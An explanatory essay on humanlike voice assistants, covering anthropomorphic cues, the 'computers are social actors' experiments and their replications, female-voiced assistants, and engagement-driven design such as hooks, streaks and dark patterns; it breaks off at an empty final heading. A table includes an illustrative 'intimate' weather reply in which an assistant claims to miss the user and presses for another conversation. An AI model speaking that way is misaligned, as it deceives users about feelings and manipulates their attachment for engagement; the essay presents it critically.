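# Humanlike voice assistants and the ethics of manipulative engagement

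## Voice assistants and the human traits they are given

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that people use mainly by talking to it. People ask it for the weather, set timers, practise a foreign language or just chat. It replies in a human-sounding voice, and often it has a name, makes jokes and appears to show feelings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that the company is working towards a future in which speech is the main way people use AI.

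Voice assistants are a kind of conversational agent, which is software that people use by talking or writing to it in ordinary language. Most new conversational agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. An AI companion is a conversational agent that its maker offers as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool. Replika, one of the best known, gained users in 2020, when lockdowns kept people apart. These labels describe what a company offers, but people don't always use the product that way, and many confide in general-purpose chatbots.

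*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as ascribing human properties, such as intentions, emotions or selfhood, to something that is not human. Anthropomorphic design, which is easily confused with it, means giving a product features that invite people to do this. Either can occur without the other. People shout at robot vacuum cleaners that no one designed to have a character, and a user can hear a chatty assistant without ascribing any human properties to it. The difference matters for blame because a company chooses its design but can only predict how users will perceive it.

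### From ELIZA to personal agents

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s and described it in a 1966 article. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly rephrases the patient's words as questions. If a user typed "You are very helpful", the program found a keyword, swapped the pronouns, cut the sentence into pieces and put the last piece into a template to produce "What makes you think I am very helpful?" When it found no keyword, it could print a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

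Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could have a real conversation with his program, ELIZA. Reactions like hers alarmed him, and he wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That may be too strong, since the anecdote is equally consistent with her knowing that she was typing to a machine and still wanting privacy for what she typed.

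Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Writers at both companies scripted jokes and stock answers to personal questions so that the products seemed to have a character. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry et al., 2023) cites an earlier survey in which a quarter of the responses from such systems included claims to human abilities or activities, such as eating, crying and having relatives.

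Voice assistants sounded fairly stiff until 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles sound directly and can laugh or change its tone. During early testing, OpenAI's staff noticed users whose language suggested they were "forming connections with the model", according to the company's safety document, quoted in the news story *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024). GPT-Live, which replaced the older voice system in July 2026, can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking.

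By late 2026 these products had also begun to act on users' behalf. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for US adults, in September. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). According to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI's rival product, Dots, browses the web, sends email and makes purchases through accounts the user connects, and it became available on the $20-a-month plan on 2 December. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots will "learn what matters to you" and illustrates them as fuzzy coloured characters. People reach Muse by text message, but ChatGPT's voice mode can now control a computer and coordinate agents on it. If a friendly manner leads users to trust an assistant, that trust now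 affects purchases and emails made in their name.

### The cues

An anthropomorphic cue is a single humanlike feature of a product. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote the fullest older catalogue of these cues as chatbots were replacing speech assistants. They stress that no threshold separates humanlike systems from the rest. Any program that interacts, uses language and fills a role that a person used to fill is already somewhat humanlike, and each added cue makes it more so.

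Some humanlike cues are in the sound of an assistant's speech, starting with its voice and intonation. "Oh no" drawn out on a falling pitch conveys sympathy that the same words in a level tone do not. Listeners infer a speaker's age, height, weight and even traits such as dominance from voice alone. Film-makers give robots and aliens an echo or a creak to mark them as nonhuman, whereas commercial assistants almost always sound like people. Fillers, as in "It's, um, about ten minutes away," also make an assistant sound human. They can legitimately cover the delay while a system computes the rest of its answer, or lower listeners' confidence in a less reliable reply. They can also help a machine pass for a person, as they did for Google's telephone system Duplex in 2018.

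The way a system refers to itself can also make it seem human. First-person speech ("I think the 9:40 is the better train") is so common that users hardly notice it, and it appears even in disclaimers. Abercrombie and colleagues quote a chatbot that was asked about the feeling of sun on skin. It denied having a body, experiences or emotions, but used "I" or "my" in nearly every sentence of the denial. A name and backstory, as in "I'm June, and I grew up by the sea," make a system seem even more human. The characters in one widely used research dataset were built from lists of such statements, including "My father used to work for Ford."

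The remaining cues concern the user. One is memory, as when an assistant asks, "How did your sister's exam go?" Among people, such a question shows that someone has been paying attention, but an assistant may need only a stored note to ask it. Other cues are claims of feeling, such as "I was worried about you", and claims of relationship, such as "You can tell me anything, we're a team." Claims of relationship place the system in a role like friend or partner. People expect loyalty, for instance, from someone in such a role, and Ferrario and colleagues argue that no conversational agent can genuinely meet these expectations.

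Their review, which covers 22 ethical studies from the era of large language models, also shows the limits of cataloguing cues. Users attribute three broad kinds of qualities to conversational agents: thinking and knowing, caring, and social behavior such as reciprocity. No cue corresponds neatly to just one of these. "I understand" can suggest comprehension or sympathy, depending on the tone. The attributions also build up over weeks of talk and role-play, and the reviewers report that only a few of the 22 studies examine this process.

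### How an assistant comes to sound warm

Developers shape an assistant's manner partly by choosing its voice. ChatGPT offers its users nine voices. Since September 2026, outside companies that build on OpenAI's speech model have had a wider selection across accents, dialects and languages, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The choice of accent matters because people tend to trust speakers who sound like members of their own group.

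The speech model then supplies timing and expression. Older assistants used one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to read the reply aloud. The language model received only the words, so a shaky voice was lost. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the next generation processed sound directly and so kept tone and pacing, but still needed a separate detector to estimate when the user had finished. The system cut people off when the estimate was too early and felt sluggish when it was too late.

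GPT-Live works without the detector. Its speech model takes in and produces sound at the same time, and many times a second it computes whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call another program. OpenAI says the system can follow pauses, interruptions and changes of pace. Speak, a language-learning company, found in early trials that the new model gave learners more time to think and cut interruptions by almost 80 per cent.

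GPT-Live's speech model hands difficult questions to a separate, more capable text model and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. The part that produces the assistant's conversational manner is therefore largely distinct from the part that works out the answer, and a developer can change one without changing the other. This weakens a possible defence of humanlike assistants, that warmth simply comes with competence.

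Persona instructions are the easiest of these choices to change. The developer writes them in the system prompt, a text that goes into the model before anything the user says and that the user normally never sees. OpenAI tells its business customers that they can set tone, pace and conversational style this way. A developer might write "You are June. You are cheerful and brief," or "You are June. You adore the user. Bring up things from earlier conversations." If the product has a memory feature, the software adds stored notes about the user to the same input, so the model can produce the question about the sister's exam.

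Training on human preferences also shapes an assistant's traits, before any developer writes a persona. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant's model so that its replies score higher. If raters choose the friendlier of two equally correct answers slightly more often than chance, the adjustment will push the model towards friendliness in general, even if nobody asks for warmth at any stage.

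Developers can also train systems to seem less human. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2022 project in which Amelia Glaese and others at DeepMind penalised their system during training for appearing to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. Human judgements also matter after training. OpenAI had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with its new and old voice systems and say which they preferred, partly to measure pleasantness. The company describes this as evaluation, not training. But a firm that releases whichever version people enjoy more is selecting for enjoyment, even if it never trains on their ratings.

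### One forecast in three versions

Suppose a user asks in the morning what the weather will be. The table gives three spoken answers, with the cues in brackets after the words that convey them.

| Version | Spoken answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Twelve degrees and cloudy. Rain from three until about eight." (*human voice, level intonation*) |
| Friendly | "Good morning! (*bright intonation*) It's twelve degrees and cloudy, and, um, (*filler*) it looks like rain from three until about eight, so I'd take an umbrella." (*first person*) |
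| Intimate | "Hey, you. (*soft, low voice*) I missed you last night. (*first person, feeling*) It's twelve degrees and cloudy, with, mm, (*filler*) rain from three until about eight, like the rain I grew up with in Galway. (*backstory*) You got soaked on Tuesday (*memory*) and I hated that. (*feeling*) Take the umbrella for me, and tell me everything tonight. It's you and me, remember?" (*relationship*) |

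The forecast is the same in all three versions, and a single text model could supply it. Even the plain version has a human voice, which is itself a cue. The friendly version adds advice that follows from the forecast. The intimate version gives the same advice but says the user should take the umbrella for the assistant's sake. It is also 53 words long, compared with ten for the plain version, and ends by asking for another conversation that evening.

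### The moral question

Machines that simulate warmth, affection or intimacy raise the question of whether it is wrong to build them, especially when the builder profits from the time, trust or money that users then give. Ferrario and colleagues write that makers have a commercial reason to add humanlike cues, which can hold users' attention, while the harms may fall on users and institutions. The 22 studies in their review do not settle whether humanlike design is wrong in itself, and some of the researchers they cover defend it on the ground that it can make people more open to seeking care. The literature is also young and mostly theoretical, with 17 of the studies dating from 2025 and six of the 22 reporting empirical work. At least one large developer, OpenAI, treats attachment as a hazard. It tested GPT-Live for emotional reliance alongside self-harm and violence, and says it will keep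 monitoring for such reliance after release.

Warmth of manner, expressed affection and simulated intimacy need separate treatment. Warmth is a way of speaking, such as using a bright tone, greeting the user or being patient with a slow speaker. A weather forecast can be friendly in this way without implying that anyone feels anything. Expressed affection presents the system as having feelings towards the user. The statement "I missed you last night" is false if nothing in the machine missed anyone. Simulated intimacy presents the exchanges as a relationship, with a shared past, a private way of talking and claims on each other, as in "It's you and me, remember?"

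Speech makes warmth harder to distinguish from affection. If an assistant sighs tenderly before the word "rain", the sigh asserts nothing, but many listeners would hear a fondness that a transcript would not show. Intimacy is also hard to locate in any single reply because it can build through repetition. A user who hears "Tell me everything tonight" once could take it as a joke, but the same line could come to feel intimate if they hear it every evening for a year.

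An objection to one of the three does not necessarily apply to the others. The objection that the intimate forecast makes false claims does not apply to the friendly one, which makes no such claims. But a critic who objects to a company earning money from trust it has cultivated by tone of voice may well object to both.

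## Why people respond socially to machines that talk

The intimate weather forecast has an effect only if listeners react to it somewhat as they would to a person. Many people react to machines this way. They thank chatbots, swear at satnavs and feel snubbed by a curt reply. Psychologists call this a social response, meaning behaviour towards a machine that follows the rules people apply to one another, such as being polite or returning a favour.

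In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two communication researchers at Stanford University, began to test in the laboratory whether people respond socially to computers. Their research programme, which Youngme Moon later joined, is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. Its central claim is that everyone automatically applies social rules to computers, even though they know that computers have no feelings and sincerely deny treating them socially. If this is right, a company that gives its product a voice and a name triggers a reaction that users did not choose and cannot easily stop. Users have more control if only some people react this way, or if people do so only with new gadgets.

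### The Stanford experiments

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe repeating published experiments on how people treat one another, with a computer in place of one of the people.

Reeves and Nass's best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give kinder answers to a teacher who asks "How was my lesson?" than to a colleague who asks the same question about that teacher. In the experiment, 22 people, one at a time, used a computer that showed only black-and-white text and buttons. It presented twenty facts, gave a test and then displayed a message that it had done a great job. Half the participants rated the session on that same computer, and half on a different computer across the room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly". Their ratings also varied less, as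 one would expect of people sparing someone's feelings. Afterwards, every participant insisted that they would never change an answer just to be polite to a computer.

In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people would do work for a computer that had helped them. Their 76 participants first used a computer to look up information, and half got very useful results while the rest got mediocre ones. In a supposedly unrelated second task, they could help a computer build a palette that matched human vision by comparing as many colours as they liked. Among participants who had got useful results, those who stayed at the same computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to an identical one. Those who stayed also worked longer, 104 seconds against 60, and made fewer mistakes.

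After mediocre results, people who stayed at the same computer made more mistakes than those who moved to another, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. This rules out the idea that changing seats simply disrupts people's work. A more mundane explanation is still possible, because people may put more effort into a system they have just seen work well.

Moon applied the idea to selling in an experiment published in 2000. A computer asked participants increasingly intimate questions and displayed personal-sounding information about itself in return. Participants later viewed 20 products, and those who saw them on the same computer rated themselves more likely to buy them than those who saw them on a different one.

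Nass, Moon and Nancy Green extended the programme to voices in a 1997 experiment on gender stereotypes. A computer with a recorded male or female voice taught participants about "love and relationships" and about "computers and technology", and a second computer with a different voice praised the teaching. Participants rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and less informative about technology than the male-voiced one. They also found praise more convincing in a male voice. Afterwards, all of them said that the voices made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous. Lee, Liao and Ryu later found, in *Children's responses to computer-synthesized speech in educational media*, that 80 fifth-graders applied gender rules even to synthetic speech.

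### Habit, inference and make-believe

Nass and Moon argued in 2000 that people respond socially to machines out of mindlessness, the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for following a familiar script without noticing what is different about the present case. Words, turn-taking and a role such as "teacher" trigger the script for dealing with people, and the user follows it before considering whether a person is there. Reeves and Nass add that the brain never needed to evolve a separate way to handle talking objects, because for nearly all of human history anything that talked was a person. This evolutionary claim is hard to test, but the mindlessness explanation does not depend on it, since a lifetime of conversation would teach people the same script.

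On this account, people respond socially to computers without believing that computers have feelings. They can therefore stop the response by reflecting on it, but only while they keep reflecting. Reeves and Nass compare this to telling oneself "it's only a movie" during a frightening film, which works but makes the plot hard to follow. They expect the response to return whenever people are tired or busy with something else.

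Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a different theory in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They treat anthropomorphism as an inference. People reason about an unfamiliar thing from the case they know best, human beings, and then correct that first guess if they have better information and a reason to use it. They anthropomorphise more when knowledge about people comes to mind easily and seems to fit, when they need to explain or predict the thing's behaviour, and when they lack company. A human voice contributes to the first of these. Reflection should therefore weaken the response in an engineer who knows how the system works, but much less in someone who is lonely or who faces a machine that keeps surprising them. On this theory, the response should vary widely between people, whereas Reeves and Nass expected it in everyone.

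Or users may be playing along. Adults talk to puppets without believing the puppets are alive, and somebody who says goodnight to Alexa may be doing the same. In *Siri, Stereotypes, and the Mechanics of Sexism*, Elder (2022) quotes the journalist Emily Dreyfuss, who enjoyed screaming at her Alexa partly because it had no heart or brain to hurt. People can keep up make-believe even when they reflect on it, because they already know the facts. If users are playing, they should stop when they get bored or when something serious depends on the answer, and they should be able to say that they were playing.

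Reeves and Nass reject the explanation that participants were pretending, because none of them mentioned doing so. They also reject the suggestion that participants were being polite to the programmer. No participant reported thinking of a programmer, and those who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness to that person would have raised the ratings of both machines. The argument about the shared programmer is good, but the argument from what participants did not say is weaker, because Reeves and Nass also maintain that people cannot report their own social responses. They discount participants' denials of politeness, so it is hard to see why a failure to mention pretending should settle the matter.

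The way people talk to voice assistants may not fit any of these explanations neatly. The philosopher D. E. Wittkower, whose work Elder discusses, describes his young daughter learning to add the word "soundtrack" when she asked Alexa for songs from her favourite films. She had to speak to Alexa as if it understood her and work out how a program sorts music. Wittkower argues that this is neither pretending that Alexa is a person nor mistaking it for one.

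### What happened when researchers tried again

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports the first direct replication of the politeness experiment. At Radboud University in the Netherlands, 132 participants, mostly in their early twenties, went through the tutoring session with the original script, in which the computer praised itself and avoided the word "I". In the original experiment, which had ten people per condition, ratings averaged 5.6 when people answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on another. In the replication, ratings averaged 5.7 on both. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed a difference as large as the original, but it could have missed a small one.

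Heyselaar suggests that the old effect depended on novelty. The Stanford participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, and a machine that commented on its own performance was strange to them. Heyselaar points out that later positive results came from technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, while negative ones came from familiar technology. This sorting is a little convenient, because it counts robots as new in 2016 and familiar by 2021, and a text chatbot as familiar in 2003.

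Heyselaar raises another possible explanation as a limitation, which is that people used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers shared data and so been polite on both. The averages fit this rather well, since both are close to the polite 5.6 of the original study and well above its franker 4.5. But raw ratings from Stanford undergraduates in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 are not really comparable. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that measured what participants assumed about the connection between the computers.

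The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. It attributes the gap to familiarity. That is plausible, but the two groups must differ in many other ways, including how they were taught to give polite evaluations.

Papers on language models still rely on the theory despite both results. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) presents it as fact that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) bases its discussion of politeness on the theory. Both cite the work of the 1990s.

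Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, 284 students read a feedback dialogue between a student and either a teacher or a chatbot, and they were receptive to polite wording from the chatbot. This falls short of the Stanford claim because the participants were judging somebody else's conversation, and because people also prefer polite wording in impersonal text, such as a letter from the tax office.

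A closer modern counterpart to the gender experiment was published in 2024. In it, 85 students at the University of California, Davis, took lessons from an app with synthetic voices, again on relationships and on technology. The voice's gender did not affect their ratings or what they remembered, but a Spanish accent lowered their ratings of the tutor's competence, knowledge and helpfulness. By contrast, Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg reported in 2020 that people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable and less competent than a male-voiced one. Listeners evidently still apply some prejudices to machines, but which ones they apply seems to depend on the task, the voices and perhaps the decade.

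### Whether a voice adds anything to text

Reeves and Nass repeated the politeness experiment with recorded human speech and found the same differences as with plain text, no larger. They concluded that people need very little prompting to respond socially.

Nass later put more weight on speech, arguing that humans evolved to treat anything that speaks as a person. Some of his results do show effects of voice that text cannot produce. When one computer used two voices, participants were politer to the voice that asked about its own performance than to the other voice, so their politeness depended on the voice rather than the machine. An assistant that sounds the same on a phone, a speaker and a car dashboard may therefore seem like a single character to its user. In a 1997 experiment by Nass and a colleague, people who answered a computer's personal questions aloud gave more cautious and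 socially acceptable answers than people who typed, clicked or wrote by hand. This effect came from the participants' own speech, and speaking aloud may simply feel less private.

Voices can also persuade. In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, Lee and Nass played people five positive reviews of a book. Listeners thought better of the book when five synthetic voices read the reviews than when one voice read them all, although none of the voices belonged to an actual reviewer. The effect persisted in a second experiment, in which the researchers first showed participants how artificial the speech was.

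All of these voices were crude or prerecorded. That had changed by 2018. *Is Google Duplex Too Human?* (O'Neal, 2018) reports a survey of 405 people who heard recorded calls by a human actor, Google's Duplex and the plainer Google Assistant. Respondents had trouble telling Duplex from the actor, did not find it eerie and only narrowly preferred the human voice. Mistaking a machine for a person is an ordinary error, unlike the Stanford participants' politeness to what they knew was a machine.

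People tend to slow down when they want to sound polite, and *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) reports that polite speech from Google's and OpenAI's models is also slower, with a particularly large effect in Google's. It seems unlikely that anyone programmed this in, so the models probably learned it from recordings of people. The old finding that voice adds nothing to text is weak evidence about assistants that can adjust their manner to the listener, because it came from a fixed recording. Trials that compare today's voice modes with text mostly measure loneliness and dependence, and a later section covers them.

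### Why assistants have sounded female

The gender of assistants' voices is the best-documented case of companies using a social tendency commercially. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate that around 70 per cent of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Amazon told a journalist that it had tried many voices on customers and that "this voice tested best". Microsoft said that a female voice was the stronger choice for a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant".

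Elder quotes these statements from both companies alongside experiments in which people judged feminine robots and assistants to be warmer and masculine ones more competent. Elder also suggests a less flattering motive. Most home assistants collect data that their makers can reuse for advertising or training, and a user who hears the assistant as a pleasant and slightly limited helper may worry less about what it records. This is a hypothesis, and the robot experiments that Elder cites for it measured impressions of warmth and ability, not worries about privacy.

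In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, published a report titled *I'd Blush If I Could*, after a reply that Apple had scripted for Siri when users called it a "bitch". As Elder recounts, the report objected that female assistants present women as "obliging, docile, and eager-to-please helpers". It warned that the products could spread Western stereotypes to communities that did not hold them, get people used to barking orders at women's voices and make harassment seem more acceptable. Early assistants made mistakes because the technology was poor, but the report objected that users heard a woman making them, which fits the old caricature of the dim secretary. Apple and Amazon rewrote some of the most flirtatious replies after a public backlash.

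Most of these objections predict how the voices will affect people, and Elder thinks the evidence is too thin to rest a case on. Researchers have found it very difficult to show that violent video games make players violent, and the effects of shouting at Alexa may be similarly hard to show. Elder's own argument draws on the Confucian idea of *li*, which covers both ceremonies and everyday manners. People need a shared code of gestures and phrases to show respect, and practising it also shapes their character. A household that insults a figure with a woman's name and voice, and gets a meek reply, is acting out a code in which women serve and do not object. Elder holds that one can criticise this without predicting that it will make anyone ruder to an actual woman. Elder asks designers to disrupt the pattern deliberately, even if the product then feels less smooth.

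Elder's argument narrows what the critic has to prove, but it still needs some evidence. The idea that manners shape character is a causal claim, though a looser one than UNESCO's.

Some harm to bystanders is easier to establish. Catesby Holmes, whom Dreyfuss interviewed, knew that Alexa had no feelings, yet hearing her husband shout at it made her as anxious as hearing people shout at each other. Her husband eventually stopped, partly because yelling at the machine felt much like yelling at a person. The psychologist Sherry Turkle worries that, over time, people who get used to ordering machines about will treat other people the same way. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* reports that some parents have complained of this in their children, and that Google introduced a "Pretty Please" feature in 2018 to encourage polite requests. The parents' complaints are a reason to run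 a study, but they cannot show what caused the rudeness.

Companies can reply that users should choose for themselves. In 2021 Apple began asking users to pick Siri's voice during set-up instead of defaulting to a female one, and ChatGPT's users can choose too. The company then no longer endorses one stereotype, but users may well follow it when they choose, and a firm that wants to sell has a reason to let them. The Star-Advertiser's *Seeking a choice of voices in conversational computing* raises this dilemma.

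Adding a male voice is also harder than it sounds. According to the UNESCO report, scripts for male assistants used more definite quantities ("five"), while those for female assistants used vaguer ones ("a few") and more personal pronouns. Focus groups found a male voice with a female script unsettling and untrustworthy. People may still hear a neutral voice as male or female, because they assign gender on very slight evidence, such as a pink bow on a robot. However, Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which some users regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else entirely. If that becomes common, both the commercial reason for female voices and the objection to them will weaken.

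### How automatic the response is

There is good evidence that people can respond socially to a machine without believing that it has a mind. The Stanford participants included programmers, and people who write "please" to ChatGPT know it is a machine. The evidence that people do this unconsciously is weaker. It comes largely from participants in small experiments who denied responding socially, and the users Capelouto (2023) describes in *Should we be polite to ChatGPT?* knew they were saying "please" and asked one another online why they kept doing it. They may even have a practical reason. *Talking Past the Machine* reports that rude prompts can worsen a language model's answers.

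How socially people respond also depends on whether they believe they are talking to a person or a machine. In one experiment, all participants typed messages to the same scripted program, but some thought that a person in the next room was replying. Those participants did much more to establish a relationship. People's social habits are evidently weaker, or at least narrower, towards machines than towards other people.

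Eun-Ju Lee reported in 2010 that people liked a computer more when it flattered them, but they also grew suspicious of its claims and dismissed its answers more often. The suspicion disappeared when Lee gave participants a second task to do at the same time. So people needed spare attention to distrust the computer, but they could distrust it and still like it more. This fits both the habit theory and Epley and colleagues' idea that people make a first guess and correct it when they can spare the effort. It fits less well with the make-believe explanation, because people who are pretending should not need spare attention to remember that they are.

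Together, the experiments strongly support the claim that talking machines trigger social habits in many people who know the machine isn't a person, especially when those people are busy or the machine is new to them. They give little support to Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds this way regardless of age and experience, and Heyselaar's result is direct evidence against that claim for desktop computers. It is still unclear how strongly people respond to current voice assistants in this way and how long the response lasts.

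## How consumer technology came to be designed for engagement

A company can get people to use its voice assistant more without knowing why they respond socially to it. It can give two versions to two groups of customers, measure how much each group talks, and keep the version that people use more. Makers of websites, games and social media worked this way for years before chatbots could converse well, and some of the same people now build assistants. Mike Krieger, for instance, studied persuasive technology at Stanford, co-founded Instagram and in 2024 became head of product at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude.

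### What engagement measures

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages, sessions or return visits. Firms like this measure because it is cheap to collect and because people generally use more of what they like. It differs from satisfaction, which is how pleased people are with the product. Somebody who asks a smart speaker for a ten-minute timer and gets it in two seconds is satisfied but has barely used the speaker.

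Benefit is harder to measure than either, because it depends on how a person's life goes afterwards. People can enjoy an evening's use and be worse off for it. Addiction, in the clinical sense, involves losing control over an activity and continuing despite serious harm. Long hours of use don't establish addiction, since a blind person who has an assistant read aloud for three hours a day may be using it exactly as they wish.

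Firms have often adopted engagement targets for respectable reasons. In 2012, YouTube began recommending videos based on how long people watched rather than how often they clicked, because clicks had rewarded misleading titles. Watch time was probably a better sign of satisfaction, but it also gave every team a reason to keep people watching.

### Computers as persuaders

B. J. Fogg, who with Nass ran the experiment on returning favours to computers, founded a laboratory at Stanford in the late 1990s to study how computers change what people think and do. In his book *Persuasive Technology* (2003), he defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception, and many of his examples were programs to help people exercise or give up smoking. He thought computers had some advantages over human persuaders, because a program can make the same request every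 day without embarrassment, and to millions of people at once. Fogg also warned that computers can affect people's emotions but have none of their own. A salesman may feel ashamed and stop when a customer is close to tears, but a program will carry on unless somebody has built it to stop.

In Fogg's 2009 behaviour model, a person acts when motivation, ability (how easy the action is) and a prompt coincide. Motivation and ease can compensate for each other, but the person won't act without a prompt. Designers concluded that making an action easier usually takes less work than making people want it more. Voice suits the model well. Someone lying in bed and mildly bored has little motivation to do anything, but talking to a bedside speaker takes only a word, and a chime can supply the prompt.

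Fogg's model works better as a checklist than as a theory. It has no units for motivation or ability, so almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. Still, designers could apply the ideas quickly. In 2007, Fogg's students built Facebook apps as coursework that attracted 16 million users in ten weeks.

### Hooks, feeds and streaks

The psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner showed in the 1950s that both the timing and the size of a reward affect behaviour. If a pigeon gets food after an unpredictable number of pecks, it pecks fast and goes on pecking long after the food stops. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described in *Addiction by Design* (2012) how the gambling industry tracked "time on device". Regular players told her they played less to win than to stay in a trance they called the machine zone.

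Critics of social media often compare a feed to a slot machine, since refreshing it may bring a message from a friend or nothing at all. The comparison is fair up to a point, but irregular timing alone doesn't show that a designer engineered it, because friends write at unpredictable times anyway, as they did when they sent letters. The criticism is stronger when a firm controls the timing, for example by holding back notifications of "likes" and releasing them in a batch.

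Nir Eyal, a consultant and former games entrepreneur, turned these ideas into a four-step method in *Hooked* (2014). The cycle begins with a trigger, such as a notification or a feeling of boredom. The user then takes an easy action, gets a variable reward and finally makes an investment by adding something that makes the product more useful next time. With an assistant, a lonely user might say "Hey, June", get a reply that may be dull or touching, and then mention a sister's exam. The next conversation can begin with the exam, while a rival assistant would have no record of it. Memory makes the investment step much stronger for an assistant than for a photo app, because the user leaves behind a record of their own life.

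Eyal also proposed an ethical test. Makers should use the product themselves and believe that it materially improves people's lives. Cynics would fail this test, but sincere people who are wrong about the effects would pass, and they are probably more common.

Other features remove the points where people would stop. Infinite scroll, which Aza Raskin devised in 2006 and later regretted, got rid of the bottom of the page, where readers used to decide whether to go on. Autoplay starts the next episode unless the viewer acts to stop it. Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran an experiment with 76 Netflix users and found that those who turned autoplay off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. In conversation, a question at the end of a reply also makes it harder to stop, because leaving it unanswered feels rude. Some companion apps answer a goodbye with a reason to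 stay, which a section below discusses.

Streaks use people's dislike of losing what they have. Duolingo, a language-learning app, counts the consecutive days on which a user has practised, and one missed day can wipe out a count of 300. Daily practice does help people learn a language, so the firm's interests and the learner's overlap a good deal. Those interests diverge when a tired user does the shortest possible lesson just to save the streak. Duolingo has also sent lapsed users a reminder, worded as if the sender were slightly hurt, that reads "These reminders don't seem to be working. We'll stop sending them for now."

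### Dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they didn't mean to, such as buying insurance with a plane ticket. More generally, a dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices that serve the provider and that they might not otherwise make. Brignull collected examples on a website and gave them names. A "roach motel" is a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. "Confirmshaming" means wording the option to refuse so that it embarrasses the user, as in "No thanks, I don't like saving money."

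Dark patterns can be very effective. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered a sample of Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value and varied how hard it was to decline. Compared with a neutral screen, mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who accepted, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it.

Infinite scroll is less clearly a dark pattern, because it hides nothing and users know that the feed continues. If increasing use were enough to make a feature a dark pattern, good writing would be one too. A warm voice raises the same problem and is harder to inspect. A regulator can photograph a hidden cancel button, but has no neutral tone of voice to compare with an affectionate one.

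### The critics and the reply to them

Tristan Harris, who had studied with Fogg and then worked at Google, sent colleagues a slide deck in 2013 urging them to respect users' attention. In a 2016 essay he argued that whoever writes the menu controls the choice, because users feel free when they pick from the options on the screen and seldom ask why they were given those options. An assistant that ends an answer with "Shall I tell you another, or would you rather talk about your day?" offers two options, both of which continue the conversation.

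James Williams, who also left Google and then took up philosophy at Oxford, made a more fundamental criticism in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). He imagines a satnav that takes drivers somewhere other than the address they entered. Nobody would keep it, he suggests, yet people accept products designed to increase minutes of use and clicks, which no user has as a goal in life. Williams worries less about the lost time than about people gradually losing track of what they wanted to do with it. This worry is serious but very hard to test, because if it is right, users answering satisfaction surveys will judge the product by goals it has helped to change.

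The usual reply is that people return to what they value. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar argument in 2026 when he asked a jury why anyone would keep using a product that was giving them a bad time, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The argument has some merit, since users know better than critics what they enjoy, and earlier critics made much the same complaints about novels and television.

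That reply assumes, though, that what people do in the moment matches what they want when they think about it. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this assumption in *Digital Addiction* (2022) with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave some of them a tool for limiting their own future use. Many set limits and cut their use substantially, which people who were happy with how much they used their phones would have had no reason to do. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on their model, and it concerns social media feeds rather than voice assistants. If it is roughly right, Zuckerberg's argument holds for about two-thirds of the time people spend on these apps.

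### How a test selects the warmer assistant

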